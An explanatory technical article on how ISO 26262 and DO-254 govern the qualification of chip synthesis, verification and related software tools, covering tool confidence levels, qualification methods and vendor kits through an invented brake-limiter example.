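# Qualification of chip design and verification tools under ISO 26262 and DO-254, and what it implies for tools that build AI

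## How software tools build and check safety-critical chips

Cars and aircraft depend on chips to control brakes, engines, cockpit displays and other equipment whose failure could injure or kill people. Engineers write a description of what a chip should do, and software tools turn the description into a circuit and help check the result. A fault in one of these tools can therefore introduce a fault into the chip or leave an existing fault undetected.

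Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that engineers can rely on a specific version of it, used in a specific way, without fully checking its output. Two documents set out when tools for car and aircraft chips need this evidence. ISO 26262 is an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and DO-254 is a guidance document for the electronic hardware of aircraft. Neither requires engineers to qualify every tool. Both let them check a tool's output by other means instead, so the quality of those checks matters a great deal.

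Chip designers cannot realistically do without these tools. Fischler, Edel and colleagues (2020) judged that translating a design into gates by hand would introduce many more errors than even an unqualified tool would. Their report, *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices*, was written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### From requirement to chip

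Suppose a chip in a car's braking system must never send more than 120 bar of hydraulic pressure to the brakes, whatever pressure the rest of the system requests. The example is invented, but its steps follow the design flow that Fischler and colleagues set out for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose internal circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Designers of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose circuits are fixed at the factory, follow much the same steps until the last one.

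The work starts without specialised tools. Engineers write the requirement in ordinary language, and other engineers review it for gaps and ambiguities. Testers use the same text to write a set of inputs and expected outputs, known as a test bench. For example, a request for 100 bar should produce 100, and a request for 200 should produce 120. Fischler and colleagues prefer testers who are not the designers, so that the tests can count as an independent check.

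Next a designer rewrites the requirement in a hardware description language such as VHDL or Verilog. These look like programming languages, but their statements describe circuitry. Here they would describe a circuit that, at every tick of the clock, compares the requested pressure with 120 and outputs the smaller of the two. The tool at this point is little more than an editor. A colleague reads the description, sometimes with the help of a program that flags risky constructions, and then a simulator runs it against the test bench. The designers whom Fischler and colleagues consulted said that, in their experience, the first run always exposes errors.

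Another tool can record which statements the tests have executed, which is called code coverage. Butka (2015), in *Advanced Verification Methods for Safety-Critical Airborne Electronic Hardware*, warned that a design can reach 100% coverage and still be wrong, and cited a microprocessor project in which code coverage directly found only 4% of the bugs.

Synthesis is the first step at which a tool shapes the product. A synthesis tool translates the hardware description into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. If the chip represents pressure as an eight-bit number, from 0 to 255 bar, a few gates can make the comparison. In binary, 120 is 01111000, so a request exceeds it if the top bit is 1, or if the next four bits are all 1 and at least one of the last three is 1. A selector then passes on either the request or 120, and eight flip-flops (one-bit memory cells)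 hold the result until the next tick.

Engineers can check a netlist by rerunning the test bench on a simulation of it. They can also use equivalence checking, which proves by computation that two descriptions of a circuit have the same logical behaviour. Butka recommends such formal methods alongside simulation wherever the hardware suits them. Engineers can also read the synthesis tool's reports. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-152A, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), calls for this review to make sure that the tool ran properly. The review is probably better at catching an aborted run or an ignored instruction than a subtle mistranslation.

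Next, a place-and-route tool assigns the netlist's elements and connections to physical positions on the chip. For an FPGA, this tool usually comes from the chip's manufacturer, because it must follow that device's detailed rules about timing, signal routing and current. The tool also needs a file of timing constraints from the designer, including the clock speed. It produces a configuration file that engineers can load onto the chip.

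Many of the possible faults here are timing faults. If the clock ticks 100 million times a second, a signal has 10 nanoseconds to leave one set of flip-flops, pass through the comparison and the selector, and settle at the next set. A long detour in the wiring can make it arrive too late. The usual check is static timing analysis, in which a tool adds up the delays along each path, without simulating any particular input, and lists the paths that are too slow. The FAA accepts this as one way to verify timing if the analysis accounts for variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing. An undetected timing fault may appear only occasionally, so a chip can pass its tests and still malfunction in service.

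The analysis also depends on an accurate timing constraints file. One project that Fischler and colleagues studied was a display controller for a new version of Scorpion, a helmet-mounted display that pilots use in the A-10, the F-16 and other aircraft. When the team tested the physical chip, the most common causes of error were wrong entries in the constraints file and a circuit board whose real timing differed from its specification.

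Finally, engineers load the configuration into a real FPGA, or send the layout of an ASIC to a factory, and then test the device, preferably on the circuit board where it will work. With some FPGAs, they can also watch internal signals through a logic analyser configured into the chip. This is the first check of the chip itself rather than a model of it, but it still covers only the inputs that engineers thought to apply.

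### How a tool can do harm

Synthesis and place-and-route tools are design tools. Their output becomes part of the product, so their errors can enter it. Simulators, timing analysers and equivalence checkers are verification tools. They only check the product, so their errors can leave a fault unnoticed but cannot create one.

A design tool's error might survive testing. Suppose, for example, that the synthesis tool drops the connection that carries the top bit of the request to the comparison in the brake limiter. A careful tester might try the limit (120), the first value above it (121) and the largest possible value (255). The faulty circuit passes all three tests, because the remaining gates still detect that 121 and 255 are too high. Yet it fails to limit any request from 128 to 248 bar, such as 200. The tester could try all 256 possible inputs here, but a real chip has far too many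 combinations of inputs and internal states to test them all.

Synthesis errors occur in real projects. Fischler and colleagues report that the same teams had found one or two such errors in half of their projects from five to ten years earlier, and that the designers could fix them by reorganising the hardware description. But neither of the two chips in the report's detailed case studies showed a synthesis error, and several other developers could not point to one in the previous decade. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and all of them come from a fairly small number of teams. Fischler and colleagues add that none of the developers would treat the absence of known errors as strong evidence that synthesis never goes wrong.

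The helmet display is an example of a tool failing to report errors. Its designers connected the modules of the chip by drawing lines in a graphical editor. A line that stopped just short of a module's input looked right on the screen but made no connection. The editor gave no warning because it treated any loose line as an intended output. Most of the errors in the first simulation were of this kind. The designers had made these mistakes, and the editor had failed to flag them. The editor is a design tool, so failures to report errors are not limited to verification tools.

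Engineers can miss a fault as easily when a tool issues too many messages as when it issues none. When the team first compiled the same design into a netlist, the tool issued more than 10,000 warnings, nearly all of them trivial or stylistic. Dealing with them all would have taken more than 300 hours, at about two minutes each. The engineers fixed the errors, scanned the warnings for anything that looked serious and tolerated the rest.

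### ISO 26262 and the automotive safety levels

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds (ISO, 2018). It addresses the hazards that arise when those systems malfunction and does not cover how well they perform when they work as designed.

The first edition of ISO 26262 was published in November 2011, and its Part 8, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2011), already covered confidence in the use of software tools. Siemens, a vendor of chip design tools, pointed out in 2017 that this edition covered the software used to design chips but gave no specific guidelines for the chips themselves. The second edition, published in December 2018 and still current, added a part on semiconductors and requirements for trucks and buses. It keeps the rules for tools in Part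 8, where they fill clause 11 (ISO, 2018).

*What Is ISO 26262?*, a page from the engineering software company Ansys, describes ISO 26262 as a set of state-of-the-art guidelines that carmakers and their suppliers can follow, not a formal regulation. It has practical force largely because carmakers commonly require it of their suppliers.

The rigour the standard demands depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Engineers assign it in the concept phase, which Part 3 of the standard covers. They list the ways the vehicle could behave dangerously and rate each hazardous situation on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily the driver or others could still avoid harm. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D. One step better on any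 single scale gives C, and further steps lead down to A and then to no ASIL, where ordinary quality management is enough. The functions that guard against a hazard inherit its level. If excess brake pressure could make a car swerve at speed, the brake limiter might well inherit a C or a D, and so would the chip that contains it.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in development. The stage record for the new Part 8 shows that ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft on 14 October 2026, so voting closes in early January 2027. This is sooner than earlier forecasts, such as Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), which placed the draft ballot in late 2027. According to ISO (2026), a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and a final draft then goes through a confirmation vote under the same rule. The published scope of the new Part 8 still lists confidence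 in the use of software tools, but ISO has not publicly released the wording of the clause, so it is too early to say whether the rules for tools will change.

### DO-254 and the aviation assurance levels

DO-254 is the older document. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 243* (2024), committees of RTCA, an American aviation standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, prepared it jointly and published it in April 2000. The European edition is called ED-80. Both organisations are now revising the document, and EUROCAE's *Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* page gives 31 March 2028 as the target date for the revised European edition, ED-80A.

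DO-254 is not law either, but it is tied much more closely to regulation than ISO 26262 is. Manufacturers must show a regulator that their aircraft comply with airworthiness regulations. In advisory circular AC 20-152A, dated 7 October 2022, the FAA recognises DO-254 as one acceptable way to do this for custom chips, and adds objectives of its own. The circular replaced AC 20-152, from June 2005. It is not legally binding, but an applicant who uses it to show compliance should follow it in all applicable respects unless the FAA accepts a deviation.

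The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had adopted nearly the same text two years earlier, as *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), which it developed jointly with the FAA. It is also voluntary. A company may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it, but few companies are likely to find that easier than following DO-254.

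Aviation's counterpart to the ASIL is the design assurance level (DAL), which is based on the effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. According to Louie de Luna of the tool vendor Aldec, level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic and level B where it could be hazardous. Level C covers major effects, D minor ones, and E no effect on safety. Both circulars apply to levels A, B and C, with fewer objectives at C, and are optional at level D. Level A is the strictest in aviation, whereas ASIL A is the least strict ASIL in cars.

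### Qualifying a tool and certifying a product

The FAA or EASA approves a type of aircraft or a piece of equipment, and the applicant's case for approval includes evidence about the tools. According to Verification Academy's *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254*, the developer must identify the tools and their intended uses in the plan for hardware aspects of certification. The FAA also expects a record of the tool's revision and the environment it needs to run. Qualification therefore applies to one version of a tool in one kind of use, and does not carry over automatically to the next release or project.

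A qualified tool does not guarantee a safe product. It could translate the brake limiter flawlessly and still produce a dangerous chip if somebody had typed 210 instead of 120 in the requirement. A certified product may also have been built with unqualified tools. Fischler and colleagues found that developers of airborne FPGAs rarely qualify their tools. They review the output by other means, test the configured chip and submit the results to the certifying authority as an independent assessment, which DO-254's decision procedure for tools allows as an alternative to qualification. ISO 26262 does not require every tool to be qualified either. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, a software vendor's guide, the need for qualification depends on the tool confidence level, a rating that engineers work out for each tool.

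## How ISO 26262 classifies a tool: impact, error detection and confidence level

Under ISO 26262, engineers base a tool's confidence level on two judgements: whether a malfunction of the tool could make the product unsafe, and how likely they are to prevent the malfunction or detect its effects. They do not have to estimate how often the tool malfunctions, so a reliable synthesis tool and a less reliable one get the same level if they do the same job in the same process, unless one detects its own errors better.

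*Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011), which is based on the final draft of the standard's first edition, gives two conditions for the rules in clause 11 to apply: an activity required by the standard relies on the tool working correctly, and engineers do not fully examine or verify the relevant output. A program that makes slides for a management meeting does not need to be classified, because no activity required by the standard relies on it.

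### From a list of tools to a confidence level

The standard specifies what a tool evaluation report must contain but leaves the procedure largely open, according to *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch. The three worked at Validas, a Munich company, and published their own six-step procedure in 2012.

Classification starts with a list of every tool in the development process. The list includes compilers, version control systems and the small helper programs that pass work from one tool to another. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* adds that tools a company writes for itself also need a confidence level.

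The engineers then describe each use of each tool. They study the process and ask users why and when they run the tool and what they do with the result. Bagnara (2020), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Compliance with ISO 26262*, lists what else to settle at this stage, including the tool's configuration, its environment and the highest ASIL involved. On configuration, Bagnara warns that changing a single compiler option can cause a source code checker to analyse the wrong code.

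The next step is to determine the tool impact (TI). For each use of a tool, Wildmoser and colleagues ask whether a failure of the tool could introduce a safety-related fault into the product, and whether it could cause such a fault to go undetected. The use gets TI1 only if both answers are no. Otherwise it gets TI2, even if the engineers do not know the answers. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German association of electrical and electronic manufacturers, also reserves TI1 for cases where there is an argument that no such possibility exists, so anyone who thinks a tool is harmless has to justify it. Few chip design tools are likely to get TI1, and Siemens puts synthesis, simulation and placement tools in TI2.

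A TI1 use needs no further analysis. For each TI2 use, the engineers list the kinds of malfunction the tool could have, whether or not anyone has found a bug that causes them. Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a file compression program. One version might corrupt files larger than 4 gigabytes in one compression mode. The engineers would list "file content corrupted", which covers this bug and any similar ones not yet found.

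One way to draw up the list is to apply guide words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of the tool's output, a technique that comes from industrial hazard studies. For the connections in a netlist, these words suggest an extra connection, a missing connection and a connection to the wrong place.

The engineers then rate tool error detection (TD) for each malfunction by looking for anything in the process that would prevent or reveal it. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues distinguish checks, which catch an error after it has occurred, from restrictions, which prevent it, for example by limiting which tool functions people use. These measures can be part of the tool or come later in the process. TD1 means high confidence that these measures will prevent or detect the malfunction and its wrong output. TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything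 else.

The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 (high confidence) | TD2 (medium confidence) | TD3 (all other cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (possible impact) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, even if the chip has to meet ASIL D, because the ASIL does not appear in the table. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 must be qualified, and the choice of method depends on both the TCL and the ASIL.

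A tool usually has several uses, and each use has several possible malfunctions. Wildmoser and colleagues rate each malfunction by the most effective measure against it, each use by its least detectable malfunction, and the tool by its worst use. A single malfunction that nobody would notice therefore puts the whole tool at TCL3.

The name "confidence level" causes some confusion. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while *Tool Classification*, Reactive Systems' analysis of its own testing program, Reactis, describes it as requiring no confidence in the tool. Both descriptions lead to the same result, but the second is closer to how the procedure works, because engineers can put a tool they completely distrust at TCL1 if they are confident of catching its errors. Siemens also objects to advertising that a tool has "achieved" a certain TCL, because the level is a classification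 and not a grade that a tool can earn.

### Why one tool can have several levels

A company might run a synthesis tool early in a project to estimate the chip's size, then discard the netlist. If nobody relies on the estimate for safety, this use is TI1. When the company later uses the same tool to produce the final netlist, that use is TI2.

The confidence level also depends on how engineers use the tool's output. Bagnara points out that they can relax or drop the qualification requirements for a compiler if they verify the compiled code by hand. But if a team cancels some tests because its code has passed a coding-rule checker, the checker needs stronger qualification evidence than before, even though the tool is unchanged.

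Changes elsewhere in the process can have the same effect. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool from the tool chain may invalidate the argument for another tool's TCL1. The people who remove a check to save time may not know which ratings depend on it.

It also limits how much a buyer can rely on a vendor's classification. In ISO's table of contents, Clause 11 has a separate heading for the validity of a predetermined confidence level. Siemens advises buyers to compare the vendor's reasons with their own process. It says that if a vendor justified TCL1 by the checks in a prescribed design flow, even a slight difference in the buyer's flow voids the certification.

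### A synthesis tool in three processes

Suppose the team that designs the brake limiter uses a synthesis tool to produce the chip's netlist. The netlist becomes part of the product, so this use is TI2. The tool could malfunction by producing a netlist with the wrong logic, such as one with the missing connection described earlier.

If nobody checks the netlist or anything made from it, nothing would reveal the error, so the rating is TD3 and the tool is at TCL3. ZVEI reaches the same result for a similar case, in which a program generates C code from a model and nobody tests the code.

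Suppose the team simulates the netlist on selected cases. As shown earlier, tests at 120, 121 and 255 bar all miss the fault. The circuit is wrong for 121 of the 256 possible requests (128 to 248 bar), so the chance that ten random tests all miss the fault is about 1 in 600. But if the fault affected only a single request, such as 200 bar, ten random tests would miss it 96% of the time. In a real chip, errors can also depend on what happened many clock ticks earlier. TD2 seems fair for a large and varied set of cases, and it gives TCL2. A strict reviewer could insist on TD3 if the team had simulated only 120, 121 and 255 bar.

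Equivalence checking covers every possible input, so the team can be highly confident of catching wrong logic. The error detection rating is therefore TD1, and the confidence level falls to TCL1. ZVEI gives its code generator TCL1 if engineers run a dedicated checking tool on the code, fully verify it through tests, reviews and static analysis, or generate it with two different tools and compare the results.

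Besides producing wrong logic, a synthesis tool could remove logic that the designers duplicated for safety. Suppose they have put two copies of the comparison on the chip, so that it can switch to a safe state if one of them breaks. Synthesis tools often merge duplicate logic to save space, so the designers have instructed the tool to keep both copies. If the tool ignored the instruction, the netlist would contain only one comparison, but it would still behave exactly like the hardware description as long as nothing broke. Neither ordinary simulation nor equivalence checking would find the error. Someone would have to look for the two copies in the netlist, perhaps with a short script.

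With both malfunctions on the list, reasonable ratings would be:

| Possible malfunction | No check | Simulation of selected cases | Equivalence checking | Equivalence checking and a search for both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The netlist has the wrong logic | TD3 | TD2 | TD1 | TD1 |
| The tool merges the two copies | TD3 | TD3 | TD3 | TD1 |
| Level of the synthesis tool | TCL3 | TCL3 | TCL3 | TCL1 |

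A team that had listed only the first malfunction would have stopped at equivalence checking and recorded TCL1. The confidence level therefore depends at least as much on which malfunctions the team lists as on the ratings.

The team also has to classify the equivalence checker. If the checker reports a difference that does not exist, engineers will investigate and find the mistake, so this malfunction is rated TD1. If it reports a match that does not exist, a faulty netlist can reach the chip, so the checker is TI2. Simulating selected cases as well might justify TD2 for this second malfunction, and TCL2 for the checker. Without any other check the rating is TD3, and the team must qualify the checker instead of the synthesis tool. The script that searches for the two copies may need qualification for the same reason.

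The team could reply that a false match does harm only if the synthesis tool has also made an error, and that both tools are unlikely to fail on the same part of the same circuit. ZVEI accepts similar reasoning for two redundant code generators. This reasoning holds only if the two tools do not share a weakness, and Slotosch and colleagues warn that separately sold compilers may contain the same commercial component. Even if the team has to qualify the checker, the exchange may be worthwhile, because the team can also use the checker to compare the netlist before and after place and route.

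### Hard cases

A text editor could corrupt a character when it saves a file, turning the limit of 120 bar into 220 even though the designer saw the correct value on the screen. Nobody can credibly argue that this is impossible, so the editor is TI2. Its level should still be TCL1, because a simulation against tests that other people wrote from the requirement would very probably expose the change. A team that writes down TI1 out of habit gets the same level, but its records will not show that the editor's rating depends on the simulation. If someone later cuts back the simulation, nobody will know to reassess the editor.

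The graphical editor in the helmet display project, which gave no warning of loose lines, is harder to classify. TI and TD are defined in terms of malfunctions, and the editor arguably did not malfunction because it was working as designed. Reactive Systems handles such cases by rating users' mistakes as well as the tool's own errors. For example, it assigns TD2 to the mistake of switching off overflow detection and forgetting to switch it back on. Under the same approach, leaving lines loose would be one of the mistakes rated for the editor.

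An engineer might write a ten-line script to filter out trivial warnings, especially after a flood of them like the one the helmet display team faced. The script is TI2 because it could delete a warning about a missing connection and let a fault go unnoticed. Validas' *What Is a Software Tool?* mentions this danger of masking errors, using tools that reformat or restructure code as its example. Nobody reads the deleted lines, so without another check the script is TD3 and needs a stricter confidence level than the synthesis tool may have. That is correct even for ten lines of code if the warnings are the only sign of the fault. If equivalence checking would reveal the same fault, losing the warning matters much less and the team can defend TD1.

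A coverage tool's errors are easier to detect in one direction than the other. If the tool wrongly reports that the tests missed a statement, an engineer will try to write a test for it and discover the mistake. If it wrongly reports the statement as covered, nobody has a reason to look again. Reactive Systems rates the first error TD1 and the second TD3, which puts the coverage function of Reactis at TCL3. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 26262* is more lenient. It suggests that a coverage tool might be TD2, and therefore TCL2, because an inexperienced user might overlook an omission and so miss the coverage goal.

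Slotosch and colleagues propose improving the rating by aiming for full coverage at two stages of testing and using a different coverage tool at each. The second tool will probably expose a gap that the first missed. They add that the two stages need equally strict goals and the same methods for designing tests.

Suppose the only check on a netlist is a tired engineer reading the synthesis tool's report. The engineer gets no confidence level, because only software tools do, but the synthesis tool's TD rating depends entirely on that review. The tool evaluation may list the measure only as "report reviewed", without recording how long the report was or how carefully the engineer read it. A team could test its reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they find. Without some evidence of this kind, TD1 is hard to justify for a long and tedious review.

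### Analysing a whole tool chain

A company that develops software or chips may use dozens of tools, many of which check one another's output. It can analyse them together, looking first for checks already in its process and adding new ones where those fall short. Slotosch and colleagues built a model for this, in which each tool can both introduce errors and catch errors from other tools. Software then works out the confidence levels and checks the model for gaps. For example, it rejects a claim that one tool checks another if no file passes between them.

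They tried the method on an automotive tool chain of 37 tools with 136 separate uses. A company was using these tools to develop software that works closely with the hardware, from requirements to maintenance. The analysts first mapped the tools, their uses and the files that pass between them. Then they added possible errors and countermeasures. The developers who used the tools reviewed these in detail, confirming some entries, rejecting others and adding their own. With only the checks and restrictions the company already had in place, 11 of the 37 tools were classified as TCL2 or TCL3 and would have needed qualification.

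The company then added more checks and restrictions, and ten of the 11 tools dropped to TCL1 while one stayed at TCL2. Most of the additions took little extra effort. One was to log every compiler call and have the user inspect the log for wrong settings. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on a person who may be tired or in a hurry. The study does not report how many errors the new checks caught, so the lower ratings do not measure how much safer the process became.

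The analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, averaging two days. Slotosch and colleagues compared it with a default classification from the literature, which classified 25 of the tools within an hour but required qualification for 12 of them. If each qualification takes ten days, qualifying those 12 tools would take 120 days, while analysing all 25 and qualifying one would take 60. On these figures, the analysis saves time whenever a qualification takes more than about four and a half days. The estimate leaves out the time engineers will spend on the added checks in later projects. However, qualification could take much longer than ten days if the vendor does not supply ready-made tests and documents.

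In a large industrial project, Wildmoser and colleagues also compared two ways of searching for tool malfunctions. In the first, they examined the tool's output with guide words. In the second, they broke the tool down into internal functions, such as loading, transforming and writing files, and considered what could go wrong in each. Both methods can in principle find every kind of failure, but the second took significantly more effort and produced long lists of near-duplicates. For example, a compression program could corrupt a file while reading it or while writing it, but the same comparison of files would reveal either error. The extra detail became useful only when a tool turned out to need qualification, because it showed which functions to test.

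### The dispute over subjective ratings

The classification depends on the difference between "high" and "medium" confidence, and neither is defined numerically. One team might give TD1 to a check that catches 90% of wrong outputs, and another might reserve it for a check that catches 99.9%. The first check misses 100 times as many errors, but both tools end up at TCL1. Siemens says that TD is subjective, and considers it hard for a vendor of chip design tools to claim TD1 without enough evidence. The two published ratings of coverage tools differ (TD3 and TD2), which suggests that the problem is real, although the two analyses may not have covered exactly the same error.

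Engineers also have an incentive to choose TD1, because the tool then needs no qualification, while TD2 may mean weeks of work. The incentive is probably strongest for products with a high ASIL, where qualification is likely to be most demanding and a wrong rating could do the most harm. Slotosch and colleagues present avoiding qualification as an opportunity to reduce costs.

Defenders of the procedure can reply that it makes people look for missing checks, which is useful even if the ratings are rough. The study of 37 tools supports this, since its analysis identified 11 tools whose possible errors the existing process did not reliably catch, and the company then added checks. The developers also rejected some proposed checks as unfeasible, so they did not accept everything that would have lowered the level. The evaluation report records the reason for each rating, so other people can challenge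 it. Bagnara includes a confirmation review by an independent party among the final steps.

This is a good defence of the analysis as a way to find gaps, but it does not show that the ratings are consistent. A single analysis cannot show whether a second team would have given the same tools the same levels. Wildmoser and colleagues recognised this in 2012 and proposed, as further work, an experiment in which several people with different backgrounds apply the method and compare results. They also proposed counting how many known tool failures each method's list would have covered. Either test would be better evidence about the ratings than another successful application by the people who designed the method.

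According to Slotosch and colleagues, the second edition of IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, avoids the TD judgement by classifying each tool without regard to later checks. It sorts tools into classes T1 to T3 and offers no way to avoid qualifying a T3 tool. Such a rule leaves less room for wishful thinking, but engineers get no credit for checking a tool's output thoroughly, and so have less reason to add checks.

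IEC 61508 may now be moving closer to the automotive approach. In a comment on Iskande's article in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a reader mentions efforts to make the option of validating a tool's output more explicit in the third edition. The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of that edition's software part (IEC, 2025) contains a mandatory annex on confidence in software tools.

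## What ISO 26262 accepts as qualification, and what a vendor's certificate shows

Engineers must qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool if they cannot add enough checks to bring it down to TCL1. ISO 26262 gives them four methods: they can rely on the tool's record in earlier projects, evaluate how its vendor develops it, test it, or choose a tool that the vendor developed under a safety standard.

Vendors often do much of this work and supply the results, sometimes with a certificate from an outside assessor. The user is still fully responsible for qualifying the tool, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021).

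### The four methods

The standard calls the first method increased confidence from use. Iskande explains that engineers must give reasons to believe the tool has already served the same purpose, in comparable use cases and under similar conditions. The evidence is a record of past projects and the problems they had. This method can miss an error in a feature that the earlier projects did not use. For example, a synthesis tool that worked well on dozens of chips without duplicate logic might still merge the two copies of the comparison in the brake limiter. The method can also miss earlier errors that nobody noticed.

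To evaluate the tool's development process, an assessor compares it with a recognised standard. For example, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited how MathWorks developed a program that generates code for industrial controllers. According to *MathWorks Simulink PLC Coder Certified by TÜV SÜD*, the audit covered software development, quality engineering and the handling of customers' bug reports. A good process should reduce the number of errors, but the audit does not look for specific errors, so it will probably miss any bug that the vendor's own tests missed.

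Validation means testing the tool on the tasks it will perform. According to Iskande, the aim is to show that the errors identified in the tool evaluation either do not occur or will be detected. Validation can miss errors that appear only in untested combinations of features. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a team that qualified an existing tool with a set of tests. The team argued that a subset of the possible cases was enough because the aim was to prove the tool's accuracy, not to cover every case. Nobody can test every case, but the tests prove accuracy only for the cases they cover, so confidence in the rest depends on how well the team chose them.

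Under the last method, the vendor develops the tool as if it were safety-related, following a standard such as ISO 26262 or IEC 61508. The evidence typically includes written requirements for the tool, design reviews, and tests for each requirement. This process can still fail if a requirement is missing. If nobody wrote down that a synthesis tool must keep duplicate logic when told to, the vendor could follow every step correctly and still deliver a tool that removes it.

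Siemens objects that auditing a process does not guarantee that people followed it. It cites experience in quality engineering, where defects occurred most often because people had not followed the process. The same objection applies to evaluating the development process. The objection is fair, though Siemens has an interest in this comparison because it qualifies its own tools by validation.

### How the recommendations change with the ASIL

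The standard recommends the methods to different degrees, depending on the confidence level and the ASIL. TASKING, a compiler vendor, lists the recommendations, which are as follows in compact form (++ means highly recommended and + means recommended):

| Method | TCL3, ASIL A–B | TCL3, ASIL C–D | TCL2, ASIL A–C | TCL2, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
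| Evaluation of the development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
| Development under a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ (disputed) |

*The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives the same values for TCL3 at ASIL C and D. The disputed entry is for development under a safety standard at TCL2 and ASIL D. Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends this method for TCL2, so a team that plans to rely on the method should check the standard itself.

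A "highly recommended" method is not compulsory, because the four methods are alternatives. Under the general rules in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers must choose an appropriate combination, prefer the more highly recommended methods, and justify their choice, even if they use only one method. A team with a TCL3 tool at ASIL D could therefore propose past use and a process evaluation, but it would have to explain why these are enough.

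The change at higher ASILs probably reflects how directly each kind of evidence bears on the tool's output. A good record and a well-run vendor are grounds to expect few errors in general, and they are relatively easy to document, so relying on them is reasonable where a failure would do limited harm. Where a failure could kill someone, it makes sense to ask for validation, which gives evidence that the tool performs its specific task correctly.

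Development under a safety standard does not fit this explanation as well, because it still largely provides evidence about a process. But it demands much more than ordinary good practice and covers the whole tool instead of a sample of its behaviour.

### Validating an equivalence checker

In the brake limiter example, the team used an equivalence checker to catch the synthesis tool's errors, and then had to qualify the checker because it could report a false match. The following validation is invented but covers the steps a real one would need.

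The team first writes down what it requires of the checker. Most importantly, the checker must report a difference if any input would make the hardware description and the netlist behave differently. It must also never report a match when it has failed to finish. The team then lists the features it will use, such as comparing eight-bit numbers, handling flip-flops and reading VHDL files. The team can leave out features it does not need, but nobody may then use them in the project without further tests.

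Next, the team builds pairs of circuits for which it already knows the right answer. Some pairs match, and others contain a planted fault, such as the missing connection for the top bit, two swapped wires or a flip-flop that starts with the wrong value. One useful pair would differ only when the request is exactly 200 bar, which random simulation would probably miss. With only 256 possible requests, the team can confirm the right answer by simulating them all. It can then plant the same kinds of fault in larger circuits that resemble its real designs.

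If the checker catches all 300 planted faults, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults. This assumes that the 300 are a fair sample of the faults that matter, which is hard to know because the synthesis tool may make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

The team also tests abnormal conditions. It might cut a netlist file off halfway, leave out a module, supply an empty file or let the computer run out of memory. The checker should stop with a clear error each time. The missing-module test is especially important because a checker might treat the module as a sealed box, compare only the rest of the design and report a match. According to Validas, the standard requires engineers to have information about how the tool behaves under anomalous operating conditions.

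Next, the team goes through the vendor's list of known bugs. The list might include a bug that makes the checker ignore wrong starting values in flip-flops when a certain speed-up option is on. The team could ban the option, have a script search each run's log for it, and add a test to confirm that the checker works correctly without it. The team must handle any new bugs it finds during validation the same way. Bagnara includes such mitigations in the validation.

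Finally, the team fixes the version and the configuration. Bagnara says that validation must take place in the user's own environment, with exactly the configuration that the project will use. He gives the example of a short C program that adds up numbers in a loop. One test with the input 1 exercises all of the compiled code if the compiler does not optimise it, but optimising for speed produces much longer code with several paths, and the same test exercises only some of them. Synthesis tools also restructure a circuit when they optimise it, so the checker should be tested on netlists made with the project's own optimisation settings.

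The qualification report records the tool's version, settings, tests, results, restrictions and workarounds. If the vendor releases a new version during the project, the team can stay with the old one or repeat the tests on the new one. Staying is often simpler, but the team has to keep watching for newly discovered bugs in the old version.

### Qualification kits and safety manuals

Building such a test suite from nothing is a lot of work, and many customers would need nearly the same one, so vendors supply qualification kits. Kits vary but may include the tool's requirements, a description of its functions, user instructions, test reports and a list of error messages. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* describes packages that also cover the vendor's development practices, release notes and errata (the list of known faults).

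Bagnara estimates that a good kit can cut qualification effort by a factor of 10 to 100. Bagnara is also chief technology officer of BUGSENG, which sells a tool for checking source code, so this is partly a vendor's estimate. But Bagnara sets demanding requirements for such a kit. It needs thousands of tests for a checker of coding rules and tens of thousands for a compiler. Users should be able to read the code that runs the tests, add their own tests and repeat any test without the kit.

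A test suite can be large and still leave features untested. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) presents a suite, which it describes as a kind of qualification kit, for tools that search for faults in models built in Simulink, a graphical design program. The tests are more precise than those in other kits about how each type of block handles numbers, but they cover a limited set of features. A buyer should ask which features a kit tests, as well as how many tests it has.

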